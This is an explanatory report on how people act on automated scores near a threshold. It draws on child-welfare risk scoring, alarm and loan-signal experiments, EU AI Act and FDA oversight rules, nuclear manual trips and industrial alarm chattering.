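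Estimates like these depend on the county's records, which contained mistakes. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) explains that one identification number could refer to several children. The county gave the researchers a new dataset in April 2022.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the tool. In 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, they found that the racial gap in investigations, which had been 10.9 percentage points, fell by 3.3 points after the launch. The change was concentrated among high-scoring reports, where an investigation is usually the default. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (2022), the gap among reports scoring 19 or 20 almost disappeared, apparently because staff investigated more of the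 high-scoring White children. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool under contract to the county. The fall can also be attributed to the tool only if nothing else changed the gap at the same time.

The two studies differ on whether the tool narrowed the gap, perhaps partly because of the software fault. Fogliato and colleagues' data end in December 2017, and the fault hid most of the flags in that period. Rittenhouse and colleagues' data run to September 2019, so they include more reports for which the default worked as intended.

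The studies also address different questions. If staff investigated every family scoring 18 or more, there would be no racial gap in investigation rates among those families, so a gap there can arise only from overrides. But Black children more often have high scores, so strict compliance across the whole scale would still produce a large overall gap. An agency has a reason to limit overrides if it wants to treat families with equal scores equally, and a reason to allow them if it distrusts the scores.

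### Strict compliance or discretion

Before the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the county, which is one argument for following the score. They also hardly ever learned what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that both false alarms and misses fell after the launch, judged by whether a child was later removed from home, with the drop in misses mainly among high-scoring reports. The racial gap in investigations also varied less between staff members, which the researchers take as a sign that the tool may have made decisions more consistent.

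If a default that staff can override reduced misses, a stricter one might reduce them further. In the first 17 months, staff left about a third of flagged reports uninvestigated, and nobody has shown that the children in those reports were safer than the score indicated.

Evidence from elsewhere gives less support to strict limits on overrides. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which staff had access to a risk score for some families and not for others. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff had the score. The results suggested that the score freed staff to concentrate on other details of the allegation, and making the score decisive would remove that benefit. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) compared 121 US counties and found that risk tools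 did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment. Staff used those tools during investigations, a later stage than in Allegheny.

The software fault is a good argument for staff discretion. If the county had always followed the displayed scores, its decisions about families would have repeated the tool's errors, and it might have taken longer to notice them. The score also predicts whether a court will remove a child from home, which is only an indirect measure of harm to the child.

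Both kinds of mistake are hard to undo. An investigator visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical records, and the family cannot get its privacy back if the investigator finds nothing. Because the tool uses past contact with child protection, the record of a needless investigation may also raise the family's score the next time someone calls. A child whom staff wrongly leave at home may be badly hurt or killed before anyone reports the family again. The county's web page also lists a third possible response, which is to offer the family services without opening an investigation. This is easier to reverse and seems best suited to borderline reports with no sign of immediate danger.

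Staff were good at recognizing when a family's score was too low, and investigations usually supported their judgment. There is little evidence that they were good at dismissing high-scoring reports. The county's rules fit this pattern fairly well, because staff need a supervisor's approval to turn away a high-scoring report but not to investigate a low-scoring one. A supervisor could reasonably also require a specific reason for turning away a high-scoring report, such as a mistaken record or a fact from the call that the tool could not have used, rather than a general impression that the family seems fine.

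The county could also test its cutoff. For reports scoring near 18, where the default is close to arbitrary, it could choose at random which ones get the flag, let staff decide as usual, and follow the children in both groups for two years. The county would then learn whether the flag protects children near the cutoff.

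## Experiments on telling people how uncertain a warning is

Designers of automated systems disagree about whether people should see that a score is close to the cutoff. Allegheny County hides the score from its hotline staff when a default applies, whereas the NTSB wants control-tower alerts to show how severe a conflict is. In laboratory experiments comparing the two approaches, each has worked better under some conditions.

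### Alarms with a middle level

An ordinary alarm is either off or on. A likelihood alarm has at least one more level, usually because its designers added a second threshold to separate uncertain warnings from more certain ones.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms, which indicate how likely a signal is. Participants did a tracking task as their main job and also decided whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition, with alarms from a simulated monitoring system. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to the load. But the advantage over an ordinary alarm appeared only when the workload was high, and only four people took part.

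Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin later ran a larger test, in which 60 people operated a simulated chemical plant. In one task, they calculated how much of each chemical to order. In the other, an alarm system checked a container of finished product every eight seconds, and they decided whether to repair it. Half the participants had a green light and a red alarm, and half also had an amber warning for a possible fault. Both systems produced 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the three-level system, 52 of these were amber and 16 were red, and 14 of the red alerts were correct. Half of each group could also open the raw data, which always showed whether the container was faulty.

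| What participants did | Two-level: red | Three-level: amber | Three-level: red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, when they had no raw data | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked the raw data, when they could | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without checking, when they could check | 1% | 1% | 63% |

People with the three-level alarm made fewer wrong decisions than the other group when neither had the raw data, but the two groups made equally few when both had it. People with the three-level alarm also completed more chemical orders, with or without the data. Those who had the data probably saved time by accepting most red alarms and checking mainly the amber warnings. The raw data was an unusually good check, though, because it took only a moment to use and was never wrong, unlike a nurse's examination or a second radiologist's opinion.

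The participants without raw data handled the amber warnings badly. They repaired 31% of the containers, which is close to the share of such warnings that are right (29% in a later experiment with a very similar system). Psychologists call this probability matching. Both kinds of error had the same penalty, so the cost formula gives a cutoff of 50%, and the best policy was to ignore every amber warning. Ignoring them all would produce 29 errors per 100 warnings, while repairing 31% of the containers at random would produce about 42.

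### Warnings that nobody can check

In the later experiment, the Berlin laboratory compared four alarm systems and gave no participants the raw data. It reported results from 59 people. One system was an ordinary alarm with a low threshold, and its alerts were right 43% of the time. Another had a higher threshold and was right 69% of the time. The other two had three and four levels. The four-level system split the warnings into weak ones (18% right) and stronger ones (50% right).

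The ordinary alarm with the higher threshold did best. It missed more faults than the other systems, but its users missed the fewest because they acted on nearly every alert. People with the four-level system did better overall than those with the low-threshold alarm, but mostly because they simplified the four-level system. Ten of the 14 ignored most of the weak warnings, and half responded to nearly all the stronger ones. The three-level system had no statistically significant advantage over the low-threshold alarm in this experiment.

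An engineer who worries about rare disasters can't simply copy the design that did best here. In this plant, 30% of containers were faulty and a miss was no worse than a false alarm, so a fairly high threshold was close to the right one. A satellite operator who wants to act on a risk of 1 in 10,000 would lose nearly all the useful alerts by raising the threshold until most alerts were right. The tendency of people who have nothing to check to turn several warning levels into a choice between acting and ignoring probably does carry over. The designer may then do better to make that choice explicit and put the cutoff in the right place.

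### Why a vaguer message can improve a decision

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) developed a theory of where to set the cutoff and tested it on loan decisions. Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant whose chance of repaying is above 50%. The AI gives an applicant 55, but the officer has a poor impression of the application, gives the score too little weight and refuses. If the bank shows only that the score is above 50, the officer can't tell a 55 from a 95. This message is stronger evidence than a 55, so the officer may now approve. Applicants who score 95 are no worse off if the message is still strong enough to get them approved. The officer knows the cutoff, so the bank withholds information without deceiving anyone.

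The theory assumes that a higher score never makes the officer less willing to approve. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the officer's own impression of each applicant, the best message would state only whether the score is above or below a suitable cutoff. This message would always work better than the full score for an officer who weighs the evidence wrongly.

The designer rarely knows that impression and needs one cutoff for everyone. Moving the cutoff changes which applicants get a favourable message and how persuasive the message is, since "above 70" is stronger evidence than "above 50". If small changes to the cutoff hardly affect who follows the message, and the people who follow it are much like everyone else, the best cutoff is approximately the one for somebody who relies on the AI alone. This is the cost-based threshold from the first section, or 50% in the loan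 example.

People who strongly distrust the AI are an exception. They may disregard even "above 50", and under the theory the cutoff should then be higher, so that a favourable message is convincing enough to follow. A warning system designed this way would increase compliance but miss more real dangers.

### The loan experiment

In October and November 2024, 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience each judged 60 real past applications, ten for practice and ten under each of five conditions. They saw no AI output, the AI's score from 0 to 100, or only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

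With the cutoff at 50, the specialists were right 74% of the time, compared with 70% with the full score and 68% with no AI. With cutoffs at 30 and 70, they were right 69% and 67% of the time, so simplifying the message did not in itself improve accuracy. They took about 43 seconds per decision with the cutoff at 50, 7% less than with the full score.

The advantage over the full score is not firmly established. It falls from 4.0 to 2.9 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the applications. It was not statistically significant among the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, who made up about two-thirds of the sample.

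The results by AI score show what happened near the cutoff.

| AI score | Correct with no AI | Correct with full score | Correct with "above or below 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | 80.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34 to 66 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67 to 100 | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |

Specialists who saw the exact score did slightly worse on middle-scoring applicants than those with no AI at all. About 61% of the middle-scoring applicants they judged had repaid, so they would have done better to approve everyone. Much of the shortfall came from refusing people who went on to repay, which happened in 26% of these cases with the full score and 15% with the cutoff message. Specialists who saw a score such as 55 apparently felt free to follow their own doubts.

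Lending is not safety-critical. A bad loan injures nobody, the applicant's situation does not get worse while the specialist thinks, and the experiment weighted both kinds of error equally. The AI also had every detail that the specialists could see, and their own impressions added nothing to its accuracy. Following it every time would have been right in 82% of cases. The experiment therefore tested how to get people to follow a system that was more accurate than they were, whereas a nurse can examine the patient and learn things that the system has no data on.

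Two lessons may still carry over to warnings. Designers should set the cutoff for a simple message based on how harmful each kind of error is, since the arbitrary cutoffs didn't help. They also shouldn't assume that an exact number is harmless near the threshold, where people may only use it as an excuse to go with their first impression.

The best message may also differ from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from the specialists' past decisions that personal cutoffs would add another 2.5 percentage points. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a follow-up experiment that gives loan officers signals based on their own earlier decisions.

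### When people can look for more evidence

An experiment on fact-checking gave a different result. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether statements were true. Participants saw an AI estimate and could follow a link to a Google search. The researchers first measured how often people were right at each AI estimate, then used the results to predict which way of presenting the estimates would work best.

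To illustrate the prediction with invented numbers, suppose people are right 70% of the time when the AI's estimate is 50%, and 90% of the time when it is 90%. If half the cases are of each kind and people see the exact estimates, they are right 80% of the time overall. A vaguer message would give the average estimate, 70%, for every case. If people are right only 76% of the time when they see that estimate, the vaguer message lowers accuracy by four percentage points. The measured results roughly followed this pattern, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that exact estimates would do best and that a three-level "stoplight" would do almost as well.

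In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five designs. Accuracy with the stoplight was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the exact estimate, and people with no AI did significantly worse than those who saw the estimate. (The stoplight showed one of three probabilities, without colours or words, so the experiment did not test whether amber is easier to understand than a number.)

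The most accurate design left confident cases to the AI and uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases made almost no difference. An estimate near 50% contains little information, and people contributed their own knowledge and searches. A system like this has to identify borderline cases and send them to someone who can investigate, but telling that person the exact score adds little.

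That benefit may shrink as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best division of work would still assign some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

The loan specialists and the fact-checkers differed most in what they could find out. Fact-checkers could search for evidence, and their judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's. In the Berlin plant, people who could open the raw data checked nearly every amber warning and made far fewer wrong decisions than those who could not. The loan specialists had no other information to check, so they could not resolve the doubt that a borderline score raised.

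People also differ in how well they weigh a probability. On a separate test, 36 of the loan specialists gave more weight to AI advice than the rest. Those 36 were right about 74% of the time with both the full score and the cutoff at 50. The others were right 69% of the time with the full score and 75% with the cutoff. Hiding the number therefore helped the people who would otherwise have given it too little weight. The fact-checkers also underused the AI, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but their independent evidence partly made up for this.

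Checking an alert takes time. The Berlin participants had eight seconds per container and a second job to do, so checking every alert meant completing fewer chemical orders. A controller with 26 seconds before a collision has even less time to spare. If people have time to check, a middle warning level can show them which alerts to choose. Otherwise the warning should probably contain an instruction.

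Similar reasoning applies to prediction sets, in which a model lists every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. For a yes-or-no decision, the useful sets are "yes", "no" and "yes or no", which amounts to a three-level alert. The stoplight result suggests that such a set could be as useful as an exact probability, at least for people who can investigate the "yes or no" cases. But the error rate doesn't reflect how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so the set might leave out a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening, even when that is well above the threshold for action.

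### Forecasts with a low-confidence label

A forecaster may also doubt the forecast itself, perhaps because the model leaves out something important. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen studied how people respond to a label expressing such doubts in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026). In three experiments, more than 900 members of the public played the operator of an electrical circuit in a wildfire-prone area. They saw a wind forecast for the next hour and chose whether to shut off the power before the wind could exceed 50 mph.

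A correct choice earned 5 cents, every shut-off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on in a dangerous wind cost 10 cents. A needless shut-off therefore left a participant 7 cents worse off than the right choice, and a miss left them 13 cents worse off. The cost formula puts the cutoff at 7 / 20, or 35%. The forecasts closest to this cutoff gave a 25% or 50% chance that the wind would cross the danger line.

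In the first experiment, with 296 people, some forecasts had a caption that gave the forecasters' confidence as low or high. A low-confidence caption made people more likely to shut off the power at 25% and less likely at 50% and 75%, which moved them towards the wrong choice on both sides of the cutoff. Bonuses depended on outcomes that matched the forecast probabilities, so shutting off the power at 25% lost 2 cents on average and leaving it on at 50% lost 3. A high-confidence caption had little effect except at 95%, where it made people slightly more willing to shut off the power.

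The participants may have been reasonable to respond to the label, since a real forecaster's doubts would be a reason to rely less on the forecast. Fygenson and colleagues leave open how much such a label should change the decision. But someone who trusts a forecast less should move their estimate towards the usual frequency of dangerous winds. If those winds are rare, that is a reason to shut off the power less often at both 25% and 75%. The participants' choices look more like a shift towards 50/50. A warning system that adds "low confidence" to a borderline alert should therefore also tell people how to act on it.

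The later experiments compared text with blurred, transparent and coloured symbols, and with similar effects drawn over the forecast itself. Most worked much like text. When the forecast had low confidence, transparent symbols and a dark "fog" around the forecast made people more cautious below the cutoff than the other designs did. Participants associated red, yellow and green more with danger than with uncertainty, which is a drawback in a display meant to show uncertainty. A "medium" label had no consistent effect of its own. Professionals may use a different threshold, because earlier work on a similar task found that grid operators tolerated much less risk than the public.

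*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that even when an AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, people can make worse decisions than they need to if they always treat a higher figure as a stronger reason to act. Suppose a system gives 100 patients a 40% risk of an illness and another 100 a 60% risk, and both figures are right on average. A nurse is worried about 20 patients in the first group, of whom 16 (80%) are ill, and 80 in the second, of whom 52 (65%) are ill. Among the patients the nurse is worried about, those with the lower score are ill more often, perhaps because the nurse worries about a low-scoring patient only after seeing something serious that the software missed. A hospital that wanted to treat patients whose risk is above 70% should treat the ones the nurse is worried about in the 40% group, but not those in the 60% group.

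*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) finds that people rejected correct accusations from an AI even when its confidence was high.

### Asking people to look again

An organisation can ask its staff to question the output instead of changing the display. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Hoong, whose specialists did better when the message led them to follow the AI more. The results may differ because loan officers at work can read documents or speak to applicants, while Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists saw only what the AI had already used.

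People can sometimes judge an automated suggestion well without seeing the evidence behind it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept moves that an AI suggested on a board. Those who were told the AI's doubts about its suggestions did about as well on every measure of decision quality as those who could see the board. They also rated the AI about 25 points less confident. A company that judged its warning system by how confident it seemed to users might therefore remove wording that helped them reject its mistakes.

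## Official guidance on acting when an automated output is uncertain

Some official guidance is quite clear about what to do with an output at the threshold. NASA advises satellite operators to manoeuvre if the collision probability is above the threshold at the commitment point, and international aviation rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once. The EU's AI Act and the US guidance on medical software cover far more kinds of system, but neither contains an instruction for a borderline score. Older guidance for nuclear plants and industrial alarms gives operators more help.

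### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are used for sensitive purposes such as biometrics, policing or credit scoring (Annex III). Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page).

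The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Suppliers have to make this possible only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

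Under Article 14, a radiologist whose software scores a scan one point above the cutoff has the right to disagree with the score, but the article contains no guidance on when to do so. The supplier's duty to make correct interpretation possible could help indirectly. For example, a nurse cannot interpret Epic's sepsis score correctly without knowing that it is not a probability. A supplier that took this duty seriously would report how often the system is wrong near the cutoff as well as on average, though Article 14 does not explicitly require it to.

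The Act also addresses only one of the two ways people misuse an output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act defines automation bias as trusting AI outputs too much. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem, alert fatigue.

Using the stop button can also create a risk. If a hospital turns off a faulty sepsis model, its patients lose their alerts, so "a safe state" has to include another way of monitoring them.

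### When the duties begin and what the drafts add

None of this is binding yet. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it shortly before that date. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Breast-screening software and sepsis models that count as medical devices will generally come under the later date. According to the amending law, aircraft equipment is in a group of products that mostly remain under their own sector's rules.

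The European Commission has not yet explained how to comply with Article 14. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, under the draft a system that is otherwise high-risk stays high-risk even if a person reviews its output.

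A draft European standard goes into more detail. The German standards body published an English version in August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comment open until 7 October. The draft has clauses on how quickly people must react, on overloaded overseers, and on cases in which nobody could intervene in real time. It also separates three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. The contents list in DIN's edition includes testing for automation bias, but no clause title refers to thresholds or borderline outputs. The clause on reaction time may be the most useful for borderline cases, because a supplier has to establish when the commitment point falls to work out how long people have to react.

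Spain's AI agency, AESIA, recommends testing overseers with a "forced error mode" in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025). In this mode, the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether staff trust it too much. The idea is good, but the planted errors would have to resemble real errors that are hard to spot. A doctor who notices an absurd insulin dose might still accept one that is slightly too high. The test also needs many cases. A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%, while catching 80 of 100 would narrow the range to about 71% to 87%. Running the test on past cases would avoid putting anyone at risk.

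The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (automated decision-making), from 2026, warns that human oversight cannot replace sound design. It treats a frequent need for intervention as a sign that a system is deficient.

Read literally, the warning would count against a deferral band, even though its designers intend the referrals. It fits better when a system gives confident wrong answers and depends on staff to catch them.

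### A face match that divides the two checkers

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that this is because a wrong match has serious consequences. It adds that the two people may come from different organisations and that one may be the system's operator.

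Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such software to keep out banned visitors. The cutoff is a similarity score of 0.80, and a visitor at the gate scores 0.81 against a photo of a banned person. The first checker thinks the photos show the same person. The second isn't sure and declines to confirm. The match has only one of the two required confirmations, so the stadium may not act on it, even if nobody proves that the visitor is someone else.

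Invented figures show why this result is sensible. Suppose 10% of matches this close to the cutoff are right, and each checker confirms 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the chance that the match is right changes as follows.

| Checkers' answers | Chance that the match is right |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One confirms, one does not | 16% |
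| Both confirm | 88% |
| One confirms, one does not, and a third confirms | 61% |

If the two reviewers disagree, turning the visitor away would be a mistake about five times out of six. The stadium could ask a third person. The Act requires "at least two" confirmations and does not forbid a third opinion, so two out of three would probably satisfy its wording. But a match confirmed this way would be right only 61% of the time. Asking more people until two confirmed the match would soon defeat the purpose of the check, so the stadium should decide in advance how many people to ask.

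The 88% figure also assumes that the two checkers work separately. If the second copies the first, the second confirmation adds nothing, and the chance that the match is right is only 47%. Even checkers who work alone will often make the same mistake when two people look very alike. The draft European standard has one clause on keeping reviewers independent and another on preventing staff, by technical means, from receiving unreviewed matches.

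While the checkers disagree, the stadium has few options. Asking the visitor for identification would be mild and reversible, but it would probably still be an action based on the match, and Article 14 makes no exception for small steps. Staff could check everyone's identification at that gate, or wait for a clearer picture from another camera and start again with a new match.

The check protects people only from false matches. A banned visitor who scores 0.79 never reaches a checker. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are among the uses in which a wrong match can do the most harm.

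### Whether overseers can do what the law expects

The best-known criticism of such rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and the combined decision is often worse than the algorithm's own. Green also argued that oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can justify a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

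Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the first objection, including the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But people sometimes oversee a system well. Allegheny County's hotline staff often made up for scores that were wrongly low, probably because they could hear the caller and open the family's records. The stadium's checkers, by contrast, have only two photographs, which the software has already compared. How well people oversee a system therefore seems to depend heavily on whether they have time and some information of their own, and Article 14 does not specifically guarantee either.

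A defender of the Act can also reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements on risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, and the Commission's draft would stop companies from using a human reviewer to avoid those requirements. This answers part of the second objection, but not the part about blame, because a supplier can provide an override button and a training course without showing that anyone uses them well.

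Green's demand for evidence is reasonable and, for borderline outputs, would not be hard to meet. Before relying on reviewers, an organisation could give them a few hundred past cases from around the cutoff and compare their errors with the system's. If the reviewers did no better, adding more of them would not help, and the organisation would need better information or a different cutoff.

### Urgent alerts and risk scores under FDA guidance

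The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the same problem through its choice of which software to regulate. Under a 2016 law, some programs that support doctors' and nurses' decisions are exempt from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency applies the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, support the clinician's judgement without directing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

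Breast-screening AI fails the first condition because it analyses images. A sepsis alert fails the last two, and the FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The agency says that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons behind a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

The FDA wants to check software more closely before it is used when clinicians will have less time to check it themselves. That makes sense for borderline alerts, since a busy nurse often cannot correct a badly chosen threshold one patient at a time.

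The FDA has relaxed its position on risk scores. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the new guidance does not allow scores in every case, but the agency will not enforce the device rules against several kinds. One example is a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted such an event within the next 24 hours. The agency would also not enforce the rules against a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it would regulate one that uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate care.

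These examples leave a wide gap between one day and 90 days, so they do not show whether a program that predicts deterioration within a week counts as time critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved the test for urgency from the third condition to the fourth without defining "time critical", which the 2022 version had also left undefined.

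For software exempt from device regulation, the FDA recommends telling the clinician which data the program used, how it performed in studies, and whether any of the patient's data were missing or corrupted. Knowing about missing data could be very helpful near a cutoff. If a hospital's threshold is 25 and a patient scores 24 without a recent blood count, a doctor who is warned about the missing result has an obvious next step in ordering the test. But because the recommendation is for exempt software, it doesn't apply directly to the urgent alerts where a missing result may matter most.

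The guidance has no advice on where to set a cutoff or what to do with a patient close to it. The FDA leaves both decisions to the clinician and the hospital.

### Shutting a reactor down by hand

Nuclear operators have clearer instructions. Their industry uses the term "conservative decision-making" for preferring the safer option when the facts are uncertain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014) as favouring prudent choices over those that are merely allowed. Staff should have to show that an action is safe before going ahead, rather than show that it is unsafe before stopping. *Safety Culture* (1991), by a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), similarly asks workers to stop and think when a problem arises, seek help if needed and avoid shortcuts.

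A nuclear reactor has an automatic protection system that shuts it down by inserting the control rods when a reading such as pressure or water level crosses a set limit, called the trip point. Plant procedures often direct operators to shut the reactor down manually before a reading reaches the trip point, if they can see that they won't be able to keep it from getting there. For example, the automatic system might trip when the water in a steam generator falls to 17% of the measured range. If a feedwater pump fails and the level is dropping quickly, the procedure might call for a manual shutdown at 25%.

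The main reason to act a few seconds before an automatic system would do the same thing is that the system might fail. On 25 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey fell below the trip point, and the protection system sent the signal to shut down, but the circuit breakers did not open. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, which nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor manually at almost the same moment. That earlier manual trip had protected the plant but also hidden the fault, so after a manual shutdown staff need to check whether the automatic system would have worked.

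Another incident at Salem 1 shows the danger of trying to keep a reactor running when something has gone wrong. In April 1994, river grass clogged the plant's cooling water intake, and the crew quickly cut power. They cut it too far, and the reactor became too cold. An operator withdrew control rods to warm it up, power rose from about 7% to 25%, and the reactor tripped automatically. Emergency pumps then started on a false signal and filled with water a vessel that normally holds some steam to control the pressure. The reactor was not damaged, but the crew had spent several minutes working close to a limit when they could have shut down and dealt with the grass afterwards.

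Operators also need the authority to stop. A 1976 US standard endorsed by the NRC lets reactor operators shut the reactor down whenever they judge its safety to be in jeopardy. It also makes them responsible for believing their instruments, and responding conservatively, until they can show that a reading is wrong. NASA gives satellite operators nearly the opposite instruction, which is to check the data before they manoeuvre. The difference is reasonable because a burn based on bad data can cause a collision, while a shutdown based on a bad reading usually costs only money.

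Shutting down a 1,000-megawatt reactor for two days forgoes 48,000 megawatt-hours, worth $2.4 million at $50 each. Suppose that nine out of ten reactors in the position described above would have tripped automatically anyway. One manual shutdown in ten would then be needless, at an average cost of $240,000 per manual shutdown. A crew that waits accepts less safety margin for a 10% chance of saving $2.4 million.

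Needless shutdowns carry safety risks too. After a shutdown, the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, so pumps and valves have to work properly for hours. Each shutdown also stresses equipment and gives the crew a complicated job. Shutting down is the safer choice near a trip point, but an operator who did it at every small fluctuation would make the plant less safe.

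However, the way the NRC measures plant performance gives operators a slight reason not to shut a reactor down. The agency counts unplanned rapid shutdowns, both manual and automatic, and a reactor that has more than three in 7,000 hours of operation can expect extra inspections. The industry objected that counting manual shutdowns might make operators hesitate to start one. That seems a fair concern, although leaving them out would let a badly run plant look better than it is.

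For slower problems, each US reactor's licence limits how long a crew may wait. It lists the equipment that must be working and how long staff have to repair it. If the licence has no instruction for a fault, the standard fallback at many plants gives the crew one hour to begin preparing for a shutdown and requires the reactor to be off within seven hours. The crew can use that time to look for the cause, but remaining uncertain does not extend the deadline.

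### Alarms that switch on and off around a limit

Refineries and chemical plants have thousands of possible alarms, and many involve a reading that hovers around a limit. Two closely related standards cover them, the American ANSI/ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. Under both, a signal should be an alarm only if it requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, the plant has to record the likely cause, what the operator should do, how long there is to act and what happens if nobody does. Engineers have to consider the commitment point before they choose the limit, because the limit must leave enough time for the response.

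The standards define a "chattering" alarm as one that repeatedly switches on and off within a short time. Plants should aim to have none. The two main remedies are a deadband and a time delay. A deadband is the gap between the levels at which an alarm with hysteresis starts and clears. An on-delay starts the alarm only after the reading has stayed over the limit for a set time, and an off-delay clears it only after the reading has stayed below the limit for a set time. For a tank level, common starting values are a deadband of 5% of the measuring range and a delay of 60 seconds.

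Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80%. A sensor reads the level every 20 seconds, and the readings are 79.5, 80.4, 79.7, 80.6, 79.8, 80.9, 79.9, 81.2, 80.3, 81.5 and 82.0. The tank is slowly filling, but ripples on the surface make the reading jump around.

| Setting | Number of alarms | Time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every upward crossing | 4 | 20 seconds |
| 5-point deadband (clears below 75%) | 1 | 20 seconds |
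| 60-second off-delay | 1 | 20 seconds |
| 60-second on-delay | 1 | 200 seconds |

Without a remedy, the alarm sounds every 40 seconds while the level hovers around 80%, a rate of 90 alarms an hour. ISA-18.2 treats about six an hour from the whole plant as manageable for one operator. All three remedies reduce the four alarms to one, but with the on-delay, the operator hears nothing for three minutes after the first crossing because each dip below 80% restarts the 60-second clock. If the level had kept rippling around 80% without rising further, the alarm might never have sounded.

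An on-delay uses up time even without ripples. If the tank overflows at 95% and fills at one point a minute, the operator has 15 minutes from the first crossing, and a one-minute delay hardly matters. If it fills at five points a minute, the operator has only three minutes, and the delay leaves two, which is too few if closing the right valve takes two and a half. A deadband avoids this problem because it never delays the first alarm, but it can be too wide. If the tank normally runs at 77%, an alarm that clears only below 75% will stay on long after the problem is over, and the operator will learn to ignore it.

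Too many alarms can contribute to a disaster. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms. A deadband would not have prevented most of them, because they came from a real and spreading fault. But operators who are used to constant chatter will find it harder to pick out the few alarms that matter.

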